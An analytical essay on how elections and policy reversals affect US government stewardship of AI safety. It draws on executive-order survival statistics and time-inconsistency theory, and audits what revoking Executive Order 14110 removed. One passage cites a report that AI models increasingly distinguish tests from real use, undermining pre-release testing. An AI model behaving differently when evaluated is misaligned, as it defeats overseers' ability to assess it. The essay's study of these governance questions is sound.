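# Political turnover, policy reversal and the reliability of governments as stewards of AI safety

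## What policy reversal is and why it might make governments poor stewards of AI safety

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden issued Executive Order 14110, on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development and use of artificial intelligence. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025).

Policy reversal is the formal undoing of a rule, order or programme, or its replacement by one with the opposite aim. For example, a US president can revoke a predecessor's executive order, a written directive to federal agencies, without anyone else's approval. Reversals often follow political turnover, a change in the people or party controlling a government or legislature. Both are common in democracies, where voters often choose a new government because they want the old one's policies undone.

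Policy reversal could be a problem for AI safety because many proposals for managing frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the companies that train them) give governments work that runs for many years, such as testing models, setting standards and investigating accidents. Stewardship means sustained responsibility for keeping AI development safe, whoever holds office. Institutions that change hands every few years may be unable to exercise it.

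### Five ways a policy can fail to last

Formal repeal is the easiest form of instability to see. The order that ended Biden's AI order rescinded 78 presidential orders and memoranda in total, by Trump's count in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) had presented these rescissions as the first of many steps.

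Redirection keeps an institution but changes its purpose. The US AI Safety Institute was a typical safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, usually without power to block a release. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety", and about a year later its parent agency also renamed and rescoped the institute's industry consortium, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. The institute has since been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It has kept working, however, so a new name is weak evidence that an institution has lost its function. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, counted more than 40 completed evaluations by May 2026,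 and in November NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced that the centre was seeking public comment on draft evaluation guidance.

A government can also weaken a policy without repealing it by cutting its staff or funding. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), expects Congress to ask how recent staffing and budget cuts have weakened CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, as AI-enabled attacks surge. The firm is forecasting a hearing and did not measure the damage, but its forecast suggests checking staffing and budgets for signs of policy reversal.

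Postponement keeps a policy from starting at all. A government can push back the start date of a duty, or a legislature can leave a bill in committee until the next election. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* warns that many current US proposals on AI may not become law before the 2028 election cycle.

Policy switches repeatedly when reversals are themselves reversed. The United States has not yet gone through a full cycle on AI, but the conditions for one exist. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* quotes Democratic Representative Yassamin Ansari calling for a pause on advanced AI development from the first day. Trump says he is "100% in favor" of superintelligence. Planning for a rule that alternates between strict and lax is much harder for a company than adapting to either one.

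Of these five, only formal repeal reliably changes the written law. Anyone who judges a policy by whether it is still formally in place will overestimate its durability, which is how long a rule or institution keeps serving its purpose.

### Who must agree to undo a rule

Legal instruments differ in how many people or bodies must agree to reverse them. Political scientists call these veto players. In the United States, the instruments rank roughly as follows.

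| Instrument | Who must agree to undo it |
|---|---|
| Executive order | The president |
| Agency rule | The agency's leaders, normally after public notice and comment, with reasons that will stand up in court |
| Statute (a law passed by Congress) | Majorities in both chambers, in practice 60 of 100 senators, and the president; or two-thirds of both chambers against the president |
| Constitution | Ordinarily two-thirds of both chambers and three-quarters of the states |

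Congress and the president can also override an agency rule by passing a law.

The 2026 midterm elections show how much the upper rungs matter. Democrats flipped at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts, according to an Associated Press count cited in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). Yet the new majority falls short of the 60 senators needed to end a filibuster (prolonged debate that the minority uses to hold up a vote) and well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, as the law firm Jones Walker notes in *AI After The Midterms* (2026). The election therefore leaves the president's existing actions on AI in place. Trump had also promised before the vote to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost, according to *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026).

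The same legislative steps that make a statute hard to repeal also make it hard to pass, and they protect it only against formal repeal. Jones Walker notes that a Congress that cannot override a veto still decides what agencies receive money to do. An office required by statute can still have almost no staff.

### The argument in four premises

The case against governments as stewards runs like this:

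1. Keeping AI development safe needs continuity over years.
2. Elections regularly replace the people in charge.
3. Successors can undo what they inherit, and they do.
4. Companies and other states know this, and act on it before any reversal happens.

If all four hold, a government's safety policy will be weaker than it looks even while it is in force.

The need for continuity is plausible, though it is an inference. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce, describes evidence on AI risks as slow to emerge and difficult to assess. It adds that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable. Both problems are reasons to have a body that keeps its people, records and access to companies for a long time. They don't imply that any particular rule should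 stay the same for a long time, and the argument for continuity is weaker when it assumes they do.

Alexander Hamilton wrote in 1788, in *Federalist 72* (reprinted by Teaching American History), that a new executive often treats reversing a predecessor's work as the best proof of his own ability. But turnover threatens a policy only to the extent that the parties disagree about it. Giella describes AI as one of the few areas with support in both US parties. In an NBC exit poll cited by MeriTalk, 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, though shared concern doesn't mean they agree on a law.

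The claim about anticipation matters most because it implies that the prospect of repeal weakens a rule from the start. If nobody anticipated repeal, the rule would be fully effective until the day it was repealed, and turnover would do harm only after that.

### Time inconsistency

The standard account of why anticipation matters comes from Kydland and Prescott's economics paper *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). It showed that a government can make the best available choice at every moment and still end up with a worse result than one bound by a rule. A plan is time-inconsistent when it is best at the outset but the government will later want to depart from it.

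In their flood-plain example, society would prefer that nobody build houses on land that floods. But once houses are there, the government's best choice is to pay for dams and levees. People foresee this and build, so the government ends up paying for protection it never wanted to provide.

In the formal version there are two periods. Let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ be the government's policies, $x_1$ and $x_2$ the decisions of private actors, and $S$ the measure of social welfare. First-period decisions depend on the policy people expect later, so $x_1 = X_1(\pi_1, \pi_2)$, while $x_2 = X_2(x_1, \pi_1, \pi_2)$. A government that waits until the second period to choose $\pi_2$ takes $x_1$ as given and picks the policy for which

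$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial \pi_2} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2} = 0.$$

The best plan made in advance has a further term on the left-hand side:

$$\frac{\partial X_1}{\partial \pi_2}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial x_1}\right].$$

This extra term is the effect of expected future policy on what people do now. By the second period, people have already made those decisions, so a government choosing afresh leaves the term out. The two policies are the same only if the term is zero.

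An example with invented numbers shows how this could apply to AI. A company is building a model worth 10 to it and to society. Safety testing has to happen during development, costs 3, and cuts the expected harm to the public from 6 to 1. The government announces that it will block any untested model. If the finished model is untested when the second period arrives, blocking it yields 0 for society and allowing it yields 10 − 6 = 4, so even a sincere government allows it. The company can foresee this, so it skips the tests and keeps 10 instead of 7. Society gets 4, but would have got 10 − 3 − 1 = 6 if the threat had been believable.

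An election can make enforcement uncertain. If the company thinks the rule will be enforced with probability $p$, it earns 7 for certain by testing and $10(1-p)$ on average by skipping the tests, so it tests only when $p$ exceeds 0.3. Suppose the current government would certainly enforce the rule but has a one in four chance of winning the next election, and its rival would certainly not enforce it. Then $p$ is 0.25 and the company does not test, even though the rule is in force when it decides.

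Kydland and Prescott derived their result without elections, assuming a fixed social objective that everyone accepts and a policymaker who looks far ahead. In their account, the problem arises because nothing makes future policymakers weigh how their choices affect the decisions people take today. A government that never faced voters would have the same problem. Turnover makes the problem worse, and Kydland and Prescott note that a change of administration immediately shifts expectations, and with them present decisions.

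The remedy is a credible commitment, a promise that others believe because breaking it later would be impossible or would harm whoever made it. Patents are a familiar example. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it, but few people would seriously propose that, because it would remove the reason to invent. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that a binding rule can still set out in advance different responses to different events.

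How much AI companies discount government policy in this way is an empirical question. Two weeks after the midterms, the law firm WilmerHale told its clients to prepare for congressional inquiries and to think carefully before making voluntary commitments. This suggests that lawyers expect companies to plan around a change of power, but it doesn't show whether companies do so.

### Agencies that rivals may inherit

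Turnover also affects how politicians build institutions. The political scientist Terry Moe argued that a winning group can give a public agency whatever structure it likes, but "it does not own what it creates" (quoted in de Figueiredo, 2001, *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation*). Opponents may win next time and take the agency over, so the group protects it in advance by writing detailed mandates, hiring professionals who will defend their own autonomy, limiting political oversight and giving the courts a larger role.

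On Moe's account, the structures that protect an agency from later governments are ones nobody would choose on technical grounds, and they constrain the agency's supporters as well as its opponents. The losing side also influences the design. Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of graduate students' notes on his 1989 essay and so only a rough guide to it, gives the example of the US workplace safety regulator, OSHA. Labour groups feared later governments, so they burdened OSHA with awkward devices to force it to act, and business groups secured a fragmented structure in exchange for compromise. An AI regulator created in the same way could outlive several governments and be too slow to do much good under any of them.

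De Figueiredo agrees that politicians look ahead but disputes the conclusion drawn from it. He models two groups that alternate in power indefinitely. Each can dismantle the other's programmes or leave them alone in the hope of the same treatment later. If the gains from cooperation are large enough, mutual restraint can last, and uncertainty about who will win makes it easier to sustain because each side expects to need the other's restraint. Close elections therefore need not lead to constant dismantling. Where one side nearly always wins, only the weaker side insulates its programmes. These are results from a model, and they are hard to test. *Strategic Delegation?*, which reports an experiment with US state legislators, notes that scholars disagree about how to measure electoral uncertainty and how to measure insulation.

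### The gap in speed

AI systems change faster than legislatures do. Bengio and colleagues reported that, as of February 2026, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. If that pace, at least a threefold increase per year, held for the two years of a single Congress, the tasks would become at least nine times longer. The Congress that convenes in January 2027 may pass few AI laws in that time. Biden's executive order on AI lasted less than fifteen months.

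Slow lawmaking leaves more elections between a law's proposal and the date it takes effect. It also worsens what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma, in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Entrenching a rule means making it harder to repeal than an ordinary decision of the same kind. If a legislature entrenches a safety test to stop the next government from repealing it, the test may be obsolete before that government takes office. Governments therefore mainly need to preserve the capacity to test models and respond to the results.

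### Replies, and what would settle them

Defenders of government stewardship can argue that most decisions survive a change of power. Trump's 78 revocations mean little without a count of the orders he left in place. A better test would track a broad sample of decisions through several changes of power and record when and why each one ended. The results would support the defenders if important rules, including technology rules, usually survived with their staff and powers intact. They would weaken the defence if the rules that lasted were mostly trivial, or if AI rules ended sooner than comparable ones.

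Reversal may also correct a mistake. To judge whether it did, one would need to know whether the successor acted on evidence of failure, and whether the replacement did better on some measure that both sides would have accepted beforehand. Mass revocation on inauguration day is a bad sign, because the new government has had no time to review each policy from the inside, but it does not prove that the revoked policies were good.

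The case against governments also depends on who would do the job instead. Bengio and colleagues found that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and that most efforts to manage AI risk remain voluntary. A company can usually rewrite its own framework without outside approval, which makes its promises about as easy to reverse as an executive order. A fair test would compare similar promises by companies and governments over the same years, counting how many each side weakened and under what pressure. If companies kept their promises despite strong commercial competition while public rules were reversed at each election, the case against governments would be strong. If both weakened their promises at similar rates, turnover would be a reason to build public institutions differently rather than hand the work to someone else.

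## Estimating how long a government decision will last

Political scientists have followed thousands of US executive orders and hundreds of federal agencies through changes of power, recording which ones ended and when. Their counts give base rates for how often a given kind of decision ends within a given time. Almost every AI rule is too young to have much of a record, so a forecast has to start from older decisions that resemble it. Choosing those decisions is the hard part, because the published rates of ending range from about one in sixteen to more than half.

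### Executive orders

*To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (Thrower 2017) studies the revocation of executive orders between 1937 and 2013 using survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients live. Survival analysis estimates a hazard rate, the chance that something ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. The method can also use cases that haven't ended yet. For example, an order signed in 2012 and still in force in 2013 adds one year of data but isn't counted as durable.

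Thrower found support for her theory that how long an order lasts depends on both its fixed features and later political conditions. Her main political predictors are whether one party controlled both Congress and the presidency when the order was signed, whether one party controls both now, and how far the current president disagrees with the one who signed it. An order signed under divided government (a president facing a Congress held by the other party) should last longer because it is likely to be more moderate.

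Lowande and Poznansky, in *Executive Action that Lasts*, extended her data to January 2021 and corrected errors, including 65 revocations credited to the wrong president. When they reran her models, adding or dropping control variables could turn a positive effect negative or make it disappear. Disagreement between the two presidents was the most robust predictor.

In their data, presidents revoked roughly 1,600 of about 6,500 orders, or about 25%. Executive Order 12553, which Ronald Reagan signed in 1986, inflates this share because it cancelled more than 360 earlier orders that the White House called "obsolete or inactive". Those cancellations make up about 23% of all the revocations in Thrower's original data. Without them, the share revoked falls to about 19% and Thrower's main effects weaken. A forecast of hostile reversals should probably exclude them.

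To reduce the influence of housekeeping like this, Lowande and Poznansky also estimated the chance that a president would revoke an order during the next full presidential term. The average was 11%. The chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party, and about 3 points higher if the order was issued under unified government.

Presidents can amend or supersede an order as well as revoke it. *Between Two Fires*, a study of how presidents alter earlier orders, found that 50% of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013 later changed. Presidents revoked 31%, amended 21% and superseded 9%, with some overlap. Fewer than 1% of the amendments essentially rewrote an order, so most amended orders kept much of their content. The study also found that presidents altered fewer orders when they faced a hostile or united Congress, or high public disapproval.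 The risk to an order therefore depends on the successor's political strength as well as party.

### Policies and outcomes

Lowande and Poznansky distinguish between a policy and its outcome. A policy is an instruction about what the government should do from now on, which somebody has to keep carrying out, and an outcome is what has happened as a result. A new president can cancel a policy with a signature but may be unable to undo its outcome.

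Lowande and Poznansky classed a presidential order's effects as hard to undo if the order released assets or staff that the government could not recover, physically moved or altered property, or assigned assets or people to a specific purpose. Selling land and declassifying documents meet this definition, but setting up a task force to write recommendations does not. About 41% of orders met it. Presidents revoked 21% of these and 30% of the others, a gap of 9 points. In the researchers' model of the next presidential term, the gap was 6.6 points.

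Lowande and Poznansky found that a change of party raised the risk of revocation mainly for orders whose effects a successor could still change. For orders with hard-to-undo effects, they could not tell whether a change of party made any difference. This pattern is only suggestive, because the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. They also inferred each order's effects from its text rather than observing them, and for 63% of orders a program made the classification by matching phrases in the title.

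In one of their case studies, President Barack Obama recalled certain military equipment, including tracked armoured vehicles and grenade launchers, from local police forces in 2015. Trump revoked the order in 2017, but the revocation had no practical effect on what the police received because the Defense Department had already scrapped most of the recalled equipment. In Michigan, the National Guard had blown up old armoured vehicles in target practice.

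The outcome of a government decision can outlast an attempt to reverse it, as the detention camp at Guantánamo Bay has. In his first week as president in 2009, Obama ordered the camp closed within a year, but it was still open when the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) appeared. The remaining detainees were difficult to try or transfer because the Bush administration had gathered little evidence usable in court and had used coercive interrogation.

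Most AI safety work is vulnerable to a change of government because people have to keep doing it. Testing new models, collecting incident reports and checking companies' security can all stop soon after the instruction to do them ends. Some one-off acts cannot be reversed. If a government publishes its testing methods, a successor cannot take the information back. Bad decisions can be just as permanent. If a government lets a company publish a dangerous model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), a later government cannot retrieve the copies.

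Lowande and Poznansky found that most executive orders had hard-to-undo effects until the early 1950s, compared with about one in five since the Reagan administration. An average that reaches back to 1937 may therefore overstate how long a modern order will last. *Persistent Unilateral Action* argues that some orders also survive because they strengthen groups that later defend them.

### Routine orders and contested ones

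The lowest overall reversal rate for executive orders is 12%, from James Pfiffner and Joshua Lee. Their Good Authority article *Trump pledged to reverse Obama’s executive orders* (2017) lists 4,244 orders issued from Harry Truman's presidency through Obama's, of which successors had reversed 508. That total includes Obama's own orders, which no successor had yet had time to undo. The count of reversals also seems to omit the 1986 clear-out, since it lists no more than 64 reversals for any president.

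Pfiffner and Lee found almost no difference between handovers to the other party and handovers within a party, with annual averages of 7.8 and 7.1. They suggest this may be because most executive orders are routine and administrative. A successor gains nothing by revoking an order that adjusts pay scales, so the order stays in force and counts as having survived.

Suppose, for illustration, that 80 of 100 orders are routine and presidents eventually revoke 10% of them, while the other 20 are contested and presidents revoke 85% of those. Presidents would then revoke 8 + 17 = 25 orders in total. The overall survival rate would be 75%, the same as the real figure, but a contested order would have only a 15% chance of lasting.

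There is some evidence that durable orders aren't just trivial ones. Lowande and Poznansky left ceremonial orders, such as those renaming buildings, out of their main analysis. They also compared their classification with an independent rating of each order's significance, and orders with hard-to-undo effects tended to rate higher. But that category still includes some routine orders, such as pay rises and exemptions from compulsory retirement, which few successors would contest.

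The Mexico City policy, which denies US aid money to foreign organisations that provide abortions or advise on them, is highly contested. Reagan introduced it, Clinton reversed it, George W. Bush restored it, Obama reversed it again, Trump restored and expanded it, and Biden reversed it. The presidency changed party five times between 1993 and 2021, and the policy changed each time. Presidents made several of these changes through memoranda, which have the same legal authority as executive orders but are not included in counts of them. Those counts therefore omit some of the most unstable decisions.

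Other policies have followed the same pattern. In 1992 George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell employees that they did not have to join a union. Clinton reversed this in 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton in 2001, and Obama reversed Bush in 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service. Rules on government secrecy have alternated between openness and restriction since the 1970s. In all these cases the parties wanted opposite things, and a new president could change the policy with his signature alone.

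Presidents may also be reversing orders faster than they used to. By the Good Authority count, only 5% of past reversals came in a president's first 30 days, and no president reversed more than eight orders in that time. George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders in his first year, according to *Between Two Fires*. Trump revoked 78 orders and memoranda on 20 January 2025. Including memoranda makes that total not strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough that base rates from before 2021 probably understate the present risk to a contested order.

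### Agencies, programmes and statutes

*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) pointed out that a 1976 study of government agencies by Herbert Kaufman was biased towards survivors, because its sample left out every agency created after 1923 and abolished before 1973. Kaufman found that only 27 of 421 agencies had ended, and his study was one source of the common belief that agencies live forever.

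Lewis instead collected 426 US agencies created between 1946 and 1997, using the government's own manual, and found that 251 had ended by the close of the period. He gives this as 62%, but the division comes to 59%, which is the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. He then estimated how various conditions changed the hazard rate:

- A president from a different party than the one in office at the agency's creation raised it by about 67%.
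- Unified government roughly doubled it.
- Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action.

Agencies were most at risk when one party had controlled both Congress and the presidency at their creation and the other party later controlled both. These agencies were about 20% less likely to survive ten years.

Lewis counted an agency as ended if the government abolished it with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. Even then, the work usually moved somewhere else. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created the Surface Transportation Board to carry on the remaining functions. So the 59% overstates how often the government stopped doing the work. It also leaves out agencies that kept their name but lost most of their staff. Lewis excluded research institutions and offices too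 small for the manual, so a small AI testing office inside a larger agency might not have counted.

Lewis also saw a problem for theories such as Terry Moe's, which hold that politicians design agencies to resist their opponents. If those opponents can easily abolish an agency, its protective structure does little to constrain them.

Programmes and laws change after enactment too. Berry, Burden and Howell (2010), in *After Enactment*, found that Congress commonly restructured federal programmes, ended them or significantly changed their funding. They argue that a Congress is most likely to transform, kill or cut the programmes it inherits when its partisan make-up differs substantially from that of the Congress that created them. If they are right, a statute protects a programme best while the programme's supporters hold enough seats.

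*Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan, 2008) examines why later Congresses soon strengthen or weaken some significant laws but leave others intact. It attributes the difference partly to conditions at enactment, particularly divided government and ideological disagreement between the House and the Senate. It also argues that complex laws are more likely to change because their effects are uncertain when they pass, and that divisive laws are more likely to change because a future majority may want to reopen them. A law on frontier AI could easily be both complex and divisive. However, an amendment can improve a law, so the rate at which laws change does not measure how often they fail.

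### Calculating survival

To turn a hazard rate into a forecast, multiply the chances of getting through each period. If $h_i$ is the risk of ending in period $i$, given survival until then, the chance of surviving $n$ periods is

$$S(n) = (1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_n).$$

The following figures are invented. A rule with a 7% risk of reversal each year has a $0.93^{10}$, or 48%, chance of lasting ten years. A second rule has a 40% risk of reversal each time the presidency changes party and no risk otherwise. If the presidency changes party twice in the decade, the second rule has a $0.6^2$, or 36%, chance of lasting ten years.

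Over ten years, the two rules have fairly similar chances of surviving, even though 40% sounds much worse than 7%. Over three years with no change of party, the second rule is certain to survive, while the first has an 80% chance. A company planning a three-year project and a government planning a ten-year one should therefore rank the two rules differently.

Changes of party are uncertain. Suppose two elections fall within the decade, and each independently has a 50% chance of bringing in the other party. The second rule's risk at each election is then half of 40%, or 20%, and its chance of surviving both is $0.8^2$, or 64%.

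Forecasters can use Lewis's estimates to adjust an agency's chance of survival. In the type of model he used, a factor that multiplies the hazard rate by $r$ turns a survival chance of $S$ into $S^r$. If an agency created by executive action has a 48% chance of lasting ten years, a comparable agency created by statute, with half the hazard, would have a chance of about $0.48^{0.5}$, or 70%. If the original agency faced an opposing president for the whole decade, its hazard would be 1.67 times as high, and its chance would fall to about $0.48^{1.67}$, or 30%.

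### Choosing a comparison class for an AI rule

Suppose a president orders AI companies to report the results of their safety tests to a federal agency. A forecaster could work through these steps:

1. **Define what would count as the end.** If the order stays in force but nobody at the agency reads the reports, most of the studies above would record a survivor. For a safety rule, the useful definition is probably that the agency no longer receives or uses the results.
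2. **Match the legal instrument.** The reporting duty is an executive order, so Lewis's figures for agencies created by statute do not apply to it.
3. **Check whether the parties disagree about it.** Look for a promise to repeal it, party-line votes on similar bills, and organised groups on each side. If there is open conflict, set aside the averages for all orders and look for policies with a similar history of conflict.
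4. **Ask what would remain the day after revocation.** The agency would keep the reports it already had, but new ones could stop. Forecast the two separately.
5. **Count the likely changes of party within the period that matters,** and estimate the risk at each one as well as the risk in ordinary years.
6. **Calculate a range from at least two comparison classes.** Judged as an ordinary executive order, the reporting duty would face perhaps a one in seven risk of revocation in the term after a change of party. Judged by the Mexico City policy, it would be almost certain to go. If the opposing party's candidates have promised to repeal it, the forecast belongs near the second figure.

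## Working out what a reversal removed from US AI policy

The reporting duty in that forecast resembles a real one. In October 2023 Biden's Executive Order 14110 required the Commerce Department to collect safety information from companies building the most powerful AI models, and 448 days later Trump revoked the order. It is hard to tell from the revocation alone what protection the country lost, because the order gave many instructions to different agencies. By January 2025 the agencies had finished some of this work, half finished some, and turned some into routines that could continue without the order. An auditor has to find out, for each instruction, what existed when the order was revoked, which legal power authorized it, and whether anyone does the same work now.

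Even the revocation is easy to attribute to the wrong order. Trump revoked Biden's policy on 20 January 2025, in one line of Executive Order 14148, according to the notes in the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. But in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), his order against state AI laws, Trump wrote that he had revoked it under Executive Order 14179 of 23 January. Order 14148 cancelled Biden's instructions, and Order 14179 dealt with what agencies had already done because of them, much of which would otherwise have stayed in place.

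### The safety components of the 2023 order

The order's strictest part was its reporting requirement. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require reports from any company developing, or planning to develop, a "dual-use foundation model" (Federal Register, 2023). The term meant a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks or evading human control. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously.

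Until the department wrote its own criteria, the duty applied to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, or $10^{23}$ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of $10^{20}$ operations per second also had to report it. At full capacity, such a cluster would take about twelve days to perform $10^{26}$ operations.

The order gave the standards agency NIST 270 days to write testing guidance. NIST had to adapt its existing frameworks on AI risk and secure software to generative AI, write procedures for red-teaming, and start work on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities. The Energy Department had to build tools to check whether models could produce nuclear, chemical or biological threats.

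The main biosecurity measure concerned companies that sell made-to-order DNA and RNA. The White House science office had to write a framework for screening orders, so that suppliers would notice a customer asking for part of a dangerous pathogen. Agencies that fund life-science research then had to require grantees to buy only from suppliers that followed the framework. The government could influence suppliers this way without a law regulating them.

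The last component covered the government's own use of AI. In March 2024, the White House budget office (OMB) issued a memorandum, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10), which required agencies to follow minimum practices whenever they used AI that affected people's safety or rights.

### What existed on the last day

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a compulsory survey to AI developers on 26 January 2024, two days before its deadline. In September it proposed a permanent rule (Federal Register, 2024) that would have required companies to report every quarter on what they had done and what they planned for the following six months. A company that fell out of scope would have had to keep filing until it confirmed seven times that nothing had changed. Public comments closed on 11 October 2024,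 and the bureau had not issued a final rule when Trump took office 101 days later.

The government had collected one round of information and was preparing to collect it regularly. After the revocation, it could keep the survey answers but was no longer instructed to collect more.

The survey's legal authority came from the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from companies to assess whether industry can support national defence. Revoking Biden's order did not change that statute, so a later president could send out another survey within weeks, provided Congress keeps the act in force. But the act is an awkward fit for AI safety. The bureau had to argue that it needed companies' test results because the military and its suppliers would come to rely on these models, and a court might accept that argument for some safety questions but not others.

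NIST published its generative-AI guides in July 2024, and they remained publicly available. NIST's guidance on preventing misuse of dual-use models, however, had reached only a second draft by January 2025. The science office published the DNA screening framework in April 2024. In May 2025, Trump's Executive Order 14292, on the safety of biological research, gave the office 90 days to revise or replace the framework.

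| Component | State on 20 January 2025 | Result of the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI developers | Answers collected | Already completed |
| Standing instruction to collect reports | In force | Revoked |
| Quarterly reporting rule | Proposed | Never finalised |
| NIST guides for generative AI | Published | Already completed |
| Screening of DNA orders | Framework published | Continued in another form, if a replacement comes into use |
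| Agency rules on AI use | In force | Continued in another form |

Compulsory reporting was the only component that obliged frontier companies to tell the government about dangerous capabilities before the public found out, and Trump has not replaced it with a similar duty. Four of the six components survived in some form, but that count understates the reversal because the components were not equally important.

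### The budget office's memoranda

The rules on agencies' use of AI are the best test of continuity, because both administrations wrote full documents on the subject. Order 14179 gave OMB 60 days to revise M-24-10 and a companion memorandum on buying AI. OMB issued the replacements in April 2025. In a fact sheet quoted in IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards*, the White House claimed that the new memoranda "fundamentally shift perspectives and direction from the prior Administration".

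Most of the administrative structure stayed the same. At least 57 agencies had appointed chief AI officers under Biden's memorandum by July 2024, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. Trump's version required any agency without one to appoint one within 60 days. It also kept the council of chief AI officers, the governance boards inside agencies and the public inventories of AI uses.

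OMB merged the two Biden categories, "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting", into a single category of "high-impact" AI. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety (Hunton, *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*). The law firm Covington's *OMB Issues First Trump 2.0-Era Requirements* (2025) lists six duties for agencies using these systems: test a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train and supervise the staff who run it, let people appeal to a human, and collect feedback. Agencies must stop using any system that does not comply.

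The reversal removed further practices that Biden's memorandum had required for rights-impacting AI, including checks on whether a system treated groups of people unfairly. These practices were the most partisan part of the memorandum, and their removal fits the earlier finding that presidents mostly leave routine administration alone and target contested policy.

The new memorandum also gave agencies more time to comply, which a comparison of the two lists of duties alone would not show. Biden had told agencies to have the minimum practices in place by December 2024. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* reports that Trump's version gave them 365 days from its publication, which moved the deadline to April 2026. An agency that had done nothing by the end of 2024 gained another sixteen months.

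The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) is more critical than Brookings. It argues that agencies now have to build more of their own safeguards. Well-funded agencies can do this but small ones may not be able to, so FAS expects protection to vary across the government. Both could be right, since Brookings compared structures and FAS looked at who has the staff to run them.

Existing law may also explain the continuity. Congress had already called for OMB guidance and inventories of this sort in the AI in Government Act of 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, so Trump could change their contents but could not lawfully eliminate them. The memoranda also govern how government bodies such as a benefits office or a border agency use AI. They have little bearing on how a company trains a frontier model, so their survival is weak evidence about whether frontier safety rules would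 last.

### Order 14179 and the Action Plan

Trump's short replacement for Biden's 2023 order made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and placed no safety duties on developers (Federal Register, 2025). It required three presidential advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify anything that might obstruct the new policy. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions as far as the law allowed.

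Because some rules take months to repeal, the order required agencies to grant every exemption that an existing rule permitted until they could finish repealing it. An agency could therefore stop applying a rule long before formally repealing it, so anyone auditing a reversal should look for exemptions as well as repeals.

The order also set a 180-day deadline for an action plan, which Trump released in July 2025. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a later White House summary of his record, describes the plan as a call to find and remove onerous regulations. That was its main focus, but the plan also recommended that the government evaluate frontier models for national security risks and that federally funded researchers buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. Biden's order had contained versions of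 both ideas. The plan's recommendations bound no one until an agency acted on them.

### The change of course in June 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary process for the government to examine frontier models before their wider release. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) described it as a fundamental shift from a hands-off approach. No election had been held since the one that brought Trump back to office.

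The most likely cause is a jump in AI models' ability to undermine computer security. Anthropic had declined to release its model Mythos to the public because it considered the model too dangerous. It then worked with other technology firms to find flaws in important software before attackers did. *The AI Cyber Fix Washington Can’t Afford To Botch* (2026), published by FDD, a Washington research institute on national security, reports that they found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month. AI was finding flaws faster than people could check and repair them.

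Cameron reports that Mythos partly inspired an earlier draft of the order. The Next Web calls one of the order's main provisions a direct response to the model. *New AI Executive Order*, by the lawyers Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026), connects the order with reports that frontier models could find and exploit software flaws at scale. Trump did not name Mythos in the text, which refers only to "new national security considerations", but the contents support the journalists' account because the review covers only cyber capabilities. A president acting on a general worry about AI safety would probably have included biological weapons or loss of human control, as Biden had.

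The order nearly failed. On 20 May the White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to a signing ceremony the next afternoon, then cancelled it after what *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes as a few last-minute calls. The paper points out that the abandoned draft already disclaimed any power to compel companies.

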